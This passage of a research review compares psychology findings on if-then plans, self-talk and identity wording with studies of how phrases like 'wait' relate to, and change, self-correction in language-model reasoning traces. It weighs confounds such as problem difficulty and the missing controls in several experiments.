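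In a typical experiment, everyone adopts the same goal and a random half also form an if-then plan. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, found that planning had an average effect of d = 0.65 across 94 tests. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) covered 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome. The average was 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*. One correction for publication bias left the overall average at 0.35, and another reduced it to 0.15 (interval 0.08 to 0.22). A randomly chosen planner does better than a randomly chosen non-planner about 60% of the time if d is 0.36, and 54% of the time if it is 0.15.

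Research on children shows a similar pattern. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, pooled 52 comparisons involving 12,957 children and found an effect of 0.31. It fell to 0.18 when they excluded outliers and to 0.15 under one correction for bias, although another correction gave 0.38. They rated only two of the 52 comparisons as having a low risk of bias. The effect is probably real, since it stays above zero even under the harshest corrections, but it may be less than half the size the 2006 average suggested.

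Two field studies show how much the effect of making a plan depends on the setting. In an English medical practice, 92% of women who had planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening attended, compared with 69% of those who had not. All 114 women had returned a questionnaire, and both groups were already highly motivated. In Pennsylvania, callers asked registered Democrats when they would vote, where they would travel from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to receive a call and 42.9% among the others. Many never answered the phone, and the estimated effect on those who did was 4.1 percentage points.

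The wording also seems to matter. Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects for plans in an if-then format and for plans that people rehearsed. Yu-kai Chou's *Implementation Intentions*, a guide for product designers, lists their effect sizes as 0.43 for if-then plans and 0.29 for simple schedules, and 0.45 with rehearsal and 0.33 without. These figures compare different studies, so something other than the format could explain part of the gap.

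Who wrote the plan matters less. The experimenter wrote it in 33 of the 52 comparisons with children, and these plans did not work significantly worse than the ones children made up. Someone else's sentence can apparently work about as well as one's own, as long as the person adopts it.

### Why a plan is not a prime

An if-then plan is not priming in the strict sense, even if it changes behaviour more reliably than any prime, because the person who makes it knows what the words are for and wants them to work.

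Part of what happens afterwards looks like priming. Bieleke and colleagues call it strategic automaticity, in which a deliberate act sets up a response that later needs little deliberation. The plan makes its cue easier to notice, so much that people attend to the cue even when this hurts their performance on another task. It also links the cue to the response, so the person can start at once without deciding again. When the planner feels like a snack, the thought of an apple may come as automatically as "nurse" after "doctor", but the planner created this link on purpose, to serve a goal.

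If a plan still depends on its goal, people should abandon the plan when following it becomes too unpleasant. Legrand and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 240 students, who had to pick a card of the right colour as fast as possible. One of the two correct cards always appeared early, so picking it was quickest, but doing so had an unpleasant consequence. The percentages below show how often students picked that card in the first and last quarters of each experiment.

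| Consequence of picking the early card | Goal only | If-then plan |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of white noise | 74% → 60% | 72% → 70% |
| Having to press the space bar repeatedly | 73% → 63% | 74% → 77% |
| Losing money | 60% → 39% | 72% → 31% |

Students with a plan put up with a nuisance that wore down students without one, but they gave up the early card when it cost them money. Bieleke and colleagues take this as evidence that plans make people persistent without making them rigid. The result shows that the plan's effect depended on its consequences, and the usual accounts of behavioural priming do not predict this when the prime is a word about old age. The result does not quite rule out a simple association, because punishment can weaken an association too.

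An implementation intention specifies both an occasion and an action, as in "If the two totals differ, I will redo the second." "Let me check" is not an implementation intention because it specifies only the action. Most self-framing phrases are closer to the plain goal statements used as the control condition in these experiments, so the advantage of the if-then format does not apply to them.

### Talking to oneself

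Self-talk is everything people say to themselves, aloud or silently. The review *Self-talk* lists problem solving, self-regulation and switching between tasks among its functions. Athletes often use it deliberately, repeating a short cue while they practise a movement, and they usually know why they are doing it. *Self-Talk and Sports Performance*, a meta-analysis of 32 studies, found a moderate average effect size of 0.48. The effect was larger for fine movements than for gross ones, and for new tasks than for familiar ones. This pattern fits the idea that the cues direct attention, since beginners have more to gain from a reminder of where to look.

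A subtler form is distanced self-talk, in which people refer to themselves by name or as "you" instead of "I". *Self-talk as a regulatory mechanism* (2014), by Ethan Kross and colleagues, reported seven studies with 585 participants. People who used distanced self-talk to prepare for a speech or for meeting a stranger felt less distress, and raters judged that they performed better. The review *Linguistic Shifts* describes the proposed mechanism as a change of perspective, in which a person who thinks "why is Helena nervous?" considers her problem roughly as she would a friend's. Participants know which words they are using because the experimenter assigns them, but they need not know what effect the wording is supposed to have.

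The later evidence is mixed. Moser, Dougherty and colleagues (2017), in *Third-person self-talk facilitates emotion regulation without engaging cognitive control*, measured brain activity while people viewed disturbing pictures or recalled bad memories, and presented the technique as relatively effortless. *An event-related potential investigation of distanced self-talk* (2022) directly replicated the work with 67 participants. Self-talk weakened a brain response to disturbing pictures without increasing a signal of preparatory effort. But the same experiment found no effect of detached reappraisal, a much better established way of calming down, so the self-talk result is somewhat harder to interpret.

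Murdoch, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of self-distanced versus self-immersed reflections among adults*, pooled 25 experiments with 2,397 participants on thinking about past stress from a distanced perspective. They found that distancing had an advantage of 0.19 (interval 0.05 to 0.33), but judged the evidence too uncertain to settle whether the technique helps.

*Pain From a Distance* (Gunnarsson and Agerström, 2024) has unusually good control conditions. In the experiment, 292 people held a hand in water at 1 °C for as long as they could. Three groups read the same nine sentences about pain from a card, except that one group's card used the participant's own name ("Helena's pain"), another's said "my pain" and the third's said "the pain". A fourth group had no card. Gunnarsson and Agerström compared the own-name group with each of the others on six measures, and one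 of the 18 comparisons was significant, about what chance would produce. However, with 73 people in each group, the experiment was designed to detect an effect of about d = 0.5 and would probably have missed one of 0.19.

Gunnarsson and Agerström distinguish strategic self-talk, which a researcher scripts, from organic self-talk, which occurs spontaneously. This is close to the distinction between off-policy and on-policy text in a language model. A person may not respond to a scripted card about signals in the nervous system as they would to their own spontaneous words. A study of organic self-talk, reported in Medindia's *Talking to Yourself in Third Person May Calm Pre-Performance Anxiety*, collected nearly 13,000 smartphone surveys from 208 adults. Before a task or a speech, people who had used their name or "you" were in a slightly better mood than those who had used "I", by about 0.09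 standard deviations. Participants chose their own words, so people who already felt calmer may have been more inclined to talk that way.

#### "Will I?" and "I will"

In 2010 Ibrahim Senay, Dolores Albarracín and Kenji Noguchi compared the effects of asking oneself a question and making a declaration. In some of their experiments, students who thought they were in a handwriting study repeatedly wrote either "Will I" or "I will" and then worked on anagrams. Those who wrote "Will I" solved more of them. The researchers proposed that a question leads people to look for their own reasons to do something, whereas a declaration settles the matter.

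Although it is labeled self-talk, this design is very close to priming. The students copied the words without knowing they had a purpose, and they weren't asking themselves anything. Each experiment also had only a few dozen participants, a weakness shared with the original walking experiments. The result is therefore weak evidence that "am I sure about this?" would help a person more than "I am sure about this".

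### Saying is believing

Describing something can also change the speaker's own view of it. In 1978 Tory Higgins and William Rholes had students read an ambiguous account of a man and then describe him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students shaded their descriptions to suit the audience. Later, their memories of the account had shifted in the same direction, and so had how much they liked the man. Students who knew the audience's opinion but never wrote a description did not show the shift.

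That last comparison separates producing the words from knowing what the audience would like to hear. Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues later compared speakers who had different reasons for tailoring their message to the audience. Those given another reason, such as a payment for pleasing the audience, also tailored their descriptions, but their memories did not shift to match. If the words had worked by association alone, a favourable description should have had much the same effect on memory whatever the reason for writing it.

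Echterhoff and Higgins conclude that speakers come to believe a description when they treat it as a view they share with the audience. On that account, speakers commit themselves to a version of events by describing it. They know they have an audience and often know they are being tactful, but they don't seem to notice that their memory has changed. Researchers have found the effect repeatedly, though much of the work comes from Higgins, Echterhoff and their collaborators, and most of the experiments are small. The effect deserves more confidence than the "Will I?" finding but less than the findings on if-then plans.

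### "Be a voter"

Identity wording replaces a verb with a noun. In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues asked registered voters, shortly before an election, questions about either "being a voter" or "voting". According to official records, 95.5% of the noun group in California voted, compared with 81.8% of the verb group. In New Jersey the figures were 89.9% and 79.0%. The researchers suggested that the noun turns voting into a way of claiming an attractive identity, so that the words act as a commitment about what sort of person one is.

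The samples were 88 people in California and 214 in New Jersey. The New Jersey results imply an interval of about 1 to 21 percentage points for the difference in turnout. Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2016 with several thousand people and found a difference of about zero. Both wordings also raised turnout less than a short, ordinary reminder to vote.

Bryan and colleagues replied that the replication had used low-profile primary elections, in which few people care about being a voter, and later argued that the choice of analysis had hidden an effect. Gerber and colleagues then ran another test in elections closer to the original ones and again found no effect. The original estimate was also improbably large. A phone call that helped people plan how to vote had raised turnout by about 4 percentage points among those who answered, and it is hard to see why changing a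 few words in a survey should have three times the effect.

The respondents knew they were answering questions about voting, but they did not know that the grammar mattered, and they did not choose the noun themselves. In both respects, the effect of the noun wording is closer to behavioural priming than planning is, and like behavioural priming, it has been hard to replicate.

### Separating the words from the intention

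The main difficulty with all this research is that the mental state behind a person's words exists whether or not the person speaks. Someone who says "I'd better go over this again" has usually already decided to do so, and would still have decided it without saying so. Yu-kai Chou cites a 1997 study in which students completed 62% of their difficult projects when they had an if-then plan and 22% when they did not. But those students had made the plans on their own, and students who cared more about a project were probably more likely to plan it.

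Assigning the words at random removes that problem, but a researcher who tells people to say "I will check my work" has also told them to check it. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* pooled 47 experiments in which a treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by d = 0.66 and behaviour changed by d = 0.36. Saying a sentence could therefore change what people did just by making them more determined, without having any other effect. The control group is also a problem, because a researcher cannot hear what its members say to themselves.

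Some designs partly avoid this problem. In one experiment that Bieleke and colleagues describe, one group told themselves that they would click very quickly when a number appeared, and another told themselves that if a number appeared, then they would click very quickly. Both groups had the same intention and used nearly the same words, so a difference between them is more plausibly due to the form of the sentence. *Emotion Regulation is Associated with Increases in Linguistic Measures* (2025) reports that people who succeeded in reinterpreting something unpleasant also thought about it more abstractly, and that changing their language was enough to produce this shift in thinking, so the same words can evidently be both a sign of a mental state and a cause of it.

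Researchers can also interfere with the words and leave the intention alone. In 2003 Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake had people alternate between two kinds of arithmetic while repeating the same few sounds aloud, which makes it hard to talk to oneself. This slowed their switching more than tapping a foot did. The slowdown was smaller when a clear sign on the page showed which operation came next. People knew throughout that they were supposed to alternate, so they had probably lost the silent reminder ("now subtract") rather than the intention.

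Deleting a phrase such as "let me check" from a language model's output leaves a milder form of the same problem, because the earlier text that made the phrase likely is still there. The model may write it again a sentence later.

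## What follows self-framing phrases in ordinary reasoning traces

The simplest way to study self-framing phrases is to let a model write freely and compare the traces that contain them with those that don't. In most of these comparisons, phrases such as "wait" are associated with wrong answers. Problem difficulty explains much of this association. The rest is consistent with the phrases being a fairly good sign of trouble in the reasoning, which the model often fails to fix after writing them.

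### How often models write "wait"

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted words such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "maybe" in 6,023 responses from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The average response had 106 of them, and "wait" made up 37%. Wrong responses had twice as many as right ones, but this comparison isn't adjusted for response length or problem difficulty.

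The word "wait" can also be very predictable. In the 100 responses that used it most, the model gave it an average probability of 0.88 at the points where it appeared. When the earlier text makes a phrase that likely, the phrase gives the model little new information. But these responses were chosen for their heavy use of the word, and the numbers aren't quite consistent. The 100 responses contained only 492 uses, about five each, whereas 37% of 106 would be about 39 in an average response.

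One "wait" also tends to lead to others. When Ding and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into 100 responses that had none, the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Ten uses in a trace may therefore not reflect ten separate moments of doubt.

*Oops, Wait* measures how likely each word is at the start of a new paragraph instead of counting how often it appears. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, "wait" had an average probability of 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in those that ended in a right one. "Therefore" was more likely in traces that ended in a right answer, at 4.1% compared with 1.6%. The words that went with wrong answers seem to depend more on a model's training than on its size. They were nearly the same in models of three sizes with the same training, but they differed between models with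 different training. In Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for example, "alternatively" had the largest gap between right and wrong traces.

### A study of a million traces

Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University carried out the largest of these studies, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, in January 2026. They asked whether models have "aha moments", in which they abandon a failing approach and find one that works. They trained three models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and saved copies of each during training. Each copy attempted every problem eight times at each of four temperatures, which control how random the sampling is.

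The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, worked on 500 maths problems from the standard MATH-500 set, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, which involve sliding vehicles around a grid to free a car. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, worked only on the maths problems. Together, the models produced about 1.04 million traces.

A trace counted as containing a shift only if it had both a cue such as "wait" and a real change of plan. A program searched for the cues, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the plan had changed. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. On 20 traces that volunteers also labelled, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 90% of the time, while pairs of volunteers agreed only 70% of the time. Human readers found no shifts in 100 responses without any cue, so the word search probably missed few.

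About 6.3% of all traces contained a shift. The small Qwen model shifted in 7.6% of its traces, and its accuracy was 2.57% in those traces and 16.44% in the rest. On its face, this suggests that a model is about one-sixth as likely to be right when its reasoning shifts.

Most of that gap comes from mixing three very different tasks.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Right with a shift | Right without | Raw gap (points) | Gap within the same problem (points) |
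|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, maths | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% | +10.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.00% | 0.02% | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 7B, maths | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 8B, maths | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

About five in six of the small model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved. Even if a shift had made no difference to accuracy in any of the three tasks, the small model would have been right in only about 5% of traces with a shift, compared with 16% of the others. About 11 of the 14 percentage points in the overall gap therefore reflect which task the model was doing.

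Shifts were also rare when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o in the same way. But the rate probably depends on the problems and on what is counted, since *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found some backtracking in nearly every attempt at a competition problem.

### Confounding by difficulty

The same distortion occurs within a task, because some maths problems are harder than others and produce both more shifts and more wrong answers. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro correct for this by giving each problem its own baseline, called a fixed effect. If p is the chance that an attempt is right, their regression has the form

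log(p / (1 − p)) = a(problem) + b × shift + c × temperature.

The term a(problem) accounts for the difficulty of each problem, so b comes from comparing attempts at the same problem. Problems that the model always or never solves provide no information about b. The last column of the table converts b into percentage points. In maths, the gap shrinks by more than half for the small Qwen model and by almost four fifths for the larger one. It remains clearly negative for all three models, while the crossword difference is no longer distinguishable from zero.

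Fixed effects control for everything about a problem that stays the same between attempts, such as its topic, its wording and whether similar problems were in the training data, but not for differences between the attempts themselves. For example, an early slip in one attempt can lead to both a "wait" and a wrong answer, while another attempt at the same problem goes smoothly.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. A model attempts one problem 100 times and makes an early mistake in 40 of them. After a mistake, writing "wait" raises its chance of a right answer from 10% to 30%. Without a mistake, it is right 90% of the time whether it writes "wait" or not.

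| | Attempts with "wait" | Right | Attempts without "wait" | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early slip | 30 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| No slip | 10 | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 40 | 18 (45%) | 60 | 46 (77%) |

The phrase never hurts in this example, and it triples the chance of recovering from a slip. Yet attempts with "wait" do 32 points worse than attempts without it on the same problem. A regression with problem fixed effects would give the phrase a large negative coefficient. The 8-point deficit in the real data could therefore arise whether the shifts hurt, do nothing or help.

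The regression in the table also pools copies of the model from different training stages without adjusting for stage. A separate regression at a single temperature does adjust for stage and still finds a 6-point deficit in maths for the small model. Length may matter too, since the models had at most 750 tokens to answer a maths problem, and one that starts again halfway through has less room to finish. In that case the shift would cause some failures, but only because of the token limit.

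In the crossword task, the instructions tell the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever an answer fails a check, so the phrase is partly a sign of a failed check by design.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro describe shifts as generally harmful to accuracy, which goes further than their design allows. Their other description, that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning, fits the evidence better. In one check on the maths problems, they counted every trace with a cue, whether or not the plan changed. Those traces were right 26% of the time, compared with 30% for the rest. When GPT-4o had confirmed a real change of plan, accuracy was only 16%. The words alone went with a much smaller deficit than the abandoned plans did. These figures are rough, though, because the check found far fewer confirmed shifts than the main analysis did at the same temperature.

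#### Signs that the problem matters more than the phrase

A shift in one attempt also makes failure in the next more likely to be observed. At the highest temperature, the larger Qwen model was right in 35% of first attempts with a shift and 65% of those without. On the second attempt, it was right 45% of the time if the first had contained a shift and 65% of the time if it had not. About two thirds of the gap remained, even though the original shift was not part of the new reasoning. Problem difficulty is the natural explanation, although mistakes could also have carried over if the first attempt was still in the model's context.

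Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, found signs of difficulty even earlier. They compared confident phrases ("I think it's correct") with uncertain ones ("I'm not 100% sure") in four reasoning models' answers to competition maths problems. The final answer was always wrong when uncertain phrases were more common, and right 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, when confident phrases were more common.

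Zhang and colleagues then looked at each model's internal activations at the last token of the question, before it had written any reasoning. From these, a simple linear classifier could predict which questions the model would go on to solve, with an accuracy of 97% to 99%. The doubts the model wrote later can't have caused this signal. Zhang and colleagues warn that the signal may partly reflect difficulty, because they had mixed easier and harder competitions and a classifier could do quite well just by distinguishing between them. That would still mean that the model's activations reflected difficulty before it wrote a single "wait".

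Controlling for length as well weakens the link further, but does not always remove it. *Know When to Stop* (2026) analyses 960 traces, 32 for each competition problem, from a model with about 4 billion parameters. Among traces of similar length, wrong ones still contained more self-contradiction and repeated calculation, but this comparison does not hold the problem fixed. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses regressions to control for problem, model and trace length together. Wrong attempts had about 0.4 more hedging words per thousand characters on one of two tasks, while the estimate for the other was too uncertain to establish a difference. Self-corrections were not clearly more common in wrong attempts on either task.

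### Tracking trouble without curing it

Whole traces give only a rough test of whether a model's doubts are accurate, because a trace can contain hundreds of steps and only some of them matter. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked at single steps instead. It divided 1,260 traces from five models into about 248,000 steps and used Google's Gemini models to label what each step does and which earlier steps it refers to. The people who labelled 31 traces by hand agreed closely with each other.

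Some steps only comment on earlier ones, as in "Looks good" or "but I am not sure". Lee and colleagues sorted these comments into positive, uncertain and negative, and had another model judge whether the earlier steps were correct. Across three reasoning models working on maths and science questions, 78.1% of steps that received positive comments were correct, compared with 66.2% for uncertain comments and 45.6% for negative ones.

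The comments therefore carry information, because accuracy should have been about the same after all three kinds if they were only a habit of style. But they are far from reliable. More than a fifth of the steps the models approved were wrong, and nearly half of those they rejected were right. Some of the pattern may also be due to difficulty, because the percentages pool steps from easy and hard questions.

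Lee and colleagues also compared steps that a model explicitly corrected with their replacements. The original steps were correct 64% of the time and the replacements 84%. The replacements were also more likely to feed into a correct final answer (20% against 5%). There were about 19 local checks of this kind per trace, compared with about six checks of a complete solution.

This result is compatible with the finding that shifts are associated with failure, because the two studies compare different things. Lee and colleagues compare a corrected step with the step it replaced, whereas d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compare a trace that changed course with one that may never have needed to. A correction can improve on a mistake even if the trace is still less likely to succeed than one without the mistake. The shifts in the Princeton study were also changes of method, which are more drastic than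 fixing a sum, and they came from much smaller models.

So a phrase can accurately signal an error without helping the model correct it. A model may write "wait" at a step that really is wrong and then fail to find the right one because the problem is too hard for it.

Even a successful correction doesn't show that the self-framing phrase caused it. "Wait, that should be 45" includes a self-framing phrase and a new calculation, and the calculation alone may account for the correction. The model may also have arrived at the new value before any doubt appeared in the text.

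In the reasoning models, 79.6% of wrong steps were not used to reach the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6% were used, but the answer was still right. The remaining 14.4% contributed to a wrong answer. A "wait" that correctly marks a mistake will therefore often make no difference to whether the answer is right.

### Before and after the answer becomes likely

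The effect of a "wait" may also depend on when it comes. *Oops, Wait* cuts each trace off at many points and measures the probability of the correct answer at each, to find where that probability jumps. It calls a "wait" before the jump "rethink" and one after it "recall". A "rethink" could help produce the jump, but a "recall" comes too late for that and can at most protect the answer or spoil it.

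The paper compares two models built on the same base. One was trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces, and the other, s1.1-32B, on about 1,000. The model with less training produced about one and a half times as many "rethink" uses, but each use in the model with more training was about four times as likely to be followed by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the right answer. It seems that 1,000 examples were enough to teach a model to write "wait", but not when to write it or how to make use of it.

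The same word had very different sequels, which suggests that the word alone doesn't cause what follows. This isn't conclusive, because the two models may also respond differently to the word. The sorting also relies on hindsight, since a "wait" counts as "rethink" because a jump came later. In a trace full of "wait", some will fall shortly before the jump by chance. The researchers call their analysis correlational and say that only interventions on individual uses could establish what the word does.

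Timing also distinguishes right from wrong answers in other data. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, *The Shape of Overthinking* reports that, by one of its measures, at least 93% of correct traces and nearly all wrong ones contained backtracking. The presence of backtracking is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is right, but its timing and length differed. It typically began after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones, and it went on for longer in the wrong ones. In the last stretch of a trace, the chance of heavy revision was about 10% if the answer was wrong and under 2% if it was right.

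Late doubts may accompany wrong answers without causing them. A model usually stops when it has settled on an answer, so a trace still full of revisions near its end is often one in which the model never found a convincing solution. Early backtracking may accompany success because an early mistake takes less work to fix, or because the problem was easy enough that the mistake stood out.

### A second attempt with a cue

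d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also went beyond observation. After each first attempt, they ran the small Qwen model again with the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The gain was only 0.45 points on crosswords and practically nothing on Rush Hour.

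However, they report no second attempt without the cue, so the gain can't be credited to the cue's wording. Luck alone is a poor explanation, because a fresh attempt would on average score 32.2% again. But a second attempt also gives the model more tokens, and if the first attempt is still in its context, the model can finish work it had to break off or compare two solutions. Any of this could help without a cue to reconsider.

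Accuracy rose by 15 points in the fifth of first attempts where the model had been least certain, as measured by average entropy, and by 6 points in the rest. The researchers take this as a reason to trigger reconsideration when a model is uncertain. But part of the difference may be regression to the mean. An attempt can be uncertain because it happened to go badly, and a plain retry would then tend to go better.

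Results from the other two models give little support to a general effect of the words. With the cue, the larger Qwen model improved from 55.1% to 61.1%, but Llama fell from 44.2% to 40.0%. In another test on the small model, three wordings gave similar results, which suggests that the exact phrase matters little. But all three stated that the model's reasoning was or might be wrong, and the analysis measured how the results varied with uncertainty, not whether a cue beat no cue. A second attempt that began with a neutral sentence of the same length would have separated the effect of the cue's meaning from the benefit of another try.

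## Experiments that insert or suppress a phrase

Researchers can test a phrase's effect directly by inserting it into a model's text or preventing the model from writing it. When they insert "Wait" after a planted mistake, many models correct the mistake. Large reasoning models usually lose little accuracy when researchers ban the word from ordinary reasoning. These findings are compatible because a planted mistake guarantees that there is an error to correct, while ordinary reasoning may not contain one.

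### The same mistake in two places

A model may leave its own mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by putting the same mistake in either the user's turn or the model's. In the first case, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the second, the user only asks the question, and "The answer is 3" appears in the model's turn, as if the model had just written it. The text is identical apart from the marker that shows who is speaking. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user at some length but ends its own turn without correcting the mistake there.

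The benchmark has three sets of mistakes. The easiest has wrong answers to 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. Another has worked solutions to 1,313 school maths problems, and GPT-4.1 inserted one error into each solution. The hardest has 448 maths problems with errors that language models made on their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each continuation reached the right answer. On a sample of 238, it agreed with two other judges 95% of the time.

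Tsui's measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own mistake / accuracy after the user's mistake).

For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, correctly answered 90.6% of the trivial questions when the mistake was the user's and 46.2% when the mistake was its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.462 / 0.906 = 0.49, so it failed to make about half of the corrections it could make. A value of 0 would mean that it made no difference whose mistake it was, and a value of 1 would mean that the model never corrected itself.

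Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when a model corrects few mistakes in either condition. On the hardest set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected 18.1% of the user's mistakes and 2.0% of its own, which gives a blind spot of 0.89.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answered without a reasoning trace. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and a few did slightly better with their own mistakes than with the user's.

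### What "Wait" adds

Tsui then appended a single word to the model's mistake and let the model continue. "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without training. "But" and "However" helped less. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| After the mistake | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
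| "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Mistake in the user's message instead | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

On the school problems, "Wait" added 61 percentage points, "But" 43 and "However" 42, so most of the gain doesn't depend on using "Wait". The choice of word also matters, because an 18-point gap between words of about the same length is too large for extra computation to explain.

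### Whether any added word would do

One objection to this experiment is that any added word may lead the model to identify its mistake. A model that has written "The answer is 3" would normally stop there, and any further word forces it to continue. The comparison with the user's mistakes has the same weakness, because a model always has to reply to a user but doesn't have to add anything to its own finished answer.

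When Tsui raised the output limit on the hardest set from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy hardly changed, so the models were not failing for lack of room. Microsoft's phi-4, for instance, recovered from 9.2% of its own mistakes with either limit. With "Wait", it recovered from 32.8% with the lower limit and 33.7% with the higher one. The models could still be failing because they stop too early. Results with "But" and "However" can't settle this because those words also signal an objection. The experiment lacks a control that adds a neutral word, such as "Next", after the finished answer.

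Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, inserted neutral words in the middle of a trace rather than at its end. They used OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have published copies from many stages of training. They chose 300 points at which the last step was correct and the model had continued without revising it. At each point they inserted either a word or nothing and generated four continuations. Another model, which did not see the inserted word, judged whether the next three sentences revised the step.

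| Inserted text | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Okay," | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |

The neutral words had about the same effect as no word. Compared with "Next", "Wait" more than doubled the rate of revision in the base model and nearly quadrupled it in the trained model. A version of OLMo-3 with different training showed the same pattern, with revision rates of 15.1% after "Wait" and 6.0% after "Next". "Hold on" worked about as well as "Wait", so the effect is not limited to "Wait".

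This is good evidence that the meaning of the word matters. It also counts against the idea that one extra token provides useful computation, since a single neutral word had no measurable effect here. In the filler experiments described earlier, filler mostly helped only when it ran to dozens of items.

The size of the effect is much less certain. A panel of experts labelled 60 sentences without knowing which model had written them. After weighting, they found revisions in 1.3% of the base model's text, where an automated judge had found them in 26.0%. Kou and colleagues therefore do not use the percentages to measure the size of the effect. A judge could also mistake a sentence that only sounds doubtful for a revision, and "Wait" makes such sentences more likely.

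Inserting "Wait" also rarely introduced errors. Every step was correct to begin with, so a changed value would nearly always have been wrong, and the judge found such changes after "Wait" in at most 1.3% of cases. Most of the apparent revisions must have been rechecks that left the result unchanged. "Wait" seems to make a model recheck its work, but this can only correct something if there is a mistake the model can detect.

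#### Errors also produce the word

Kou and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, testing whether an error makes the model more likely to write "wait". They took a passage of correct steps, made a copy with one arithmetic error, and counted how often the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. The trained OLMo-3 did so after 73.7% of the passages with an error and 25.4% of those without. For the base model, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%.

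An error makes the model more likely to write "wait", and writing it makes the model more likely to check its work again. The word can therefore both reflect the earlier text and affect what comes next. Reinforcement learning made the model better at telling errors from correct steps, but also more likely to write "wait" when nothing was wrong.

### Where the habit comes from

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the models' training data. People who write example answers usually submit a finished version without the mistakes they made along the way, so a model trained on these answers seldom sees an author write something false and then correct it.

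To check this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "Alternatively" in several training sets. In five ordinary sets of instructions and answers, the median example had none and the 95th percentile was only one. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. The s1K-1.1 set fits less well. Its median is zero, although *Oops, Wait* found that the model trained on its roughly 1,000 examples uses "wait" freely. The count may have left out part of the set's text.

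A training experiment gives stronger support. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the school problems, it recovered from 1.9% of its own mistakes before the training and 36.3% afterwards. More than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with maths, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics. The 76.0% drop slightly overstates the improvement, because the model also became worse at correcting the user, which lowers the blind-spot ratio too.

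Kou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by tracing "wait" through the training of many models. Among models whose base model did not use the word, 13 of the 14 fine-tuned on reasoning traces used it, compared with one of the 18 trained only with reinforcement learning. In OLMo-3, its frequency rose from about 0.04 uses per thousand tokens after the first stage of training to about 4 after a stage whose data included reasoning traces.

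These findings fit the earlier explanation that models have learned to associate "wait" with the rechecking that usually follows it. They don't fully explain why the word works so well in Tsui's 14 models, most of which saw few examples of self-correction in their later training. Tsui suggests that the association comes from the much larger body of ordinary text the models were first trained on, but did not test this.

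### What "Wait" does inside the model

The word might also work by making a model treat its own answer as someone else's. Models readily correct users, so this would explain the improvement. It would also resemble distanced self-talk in people.

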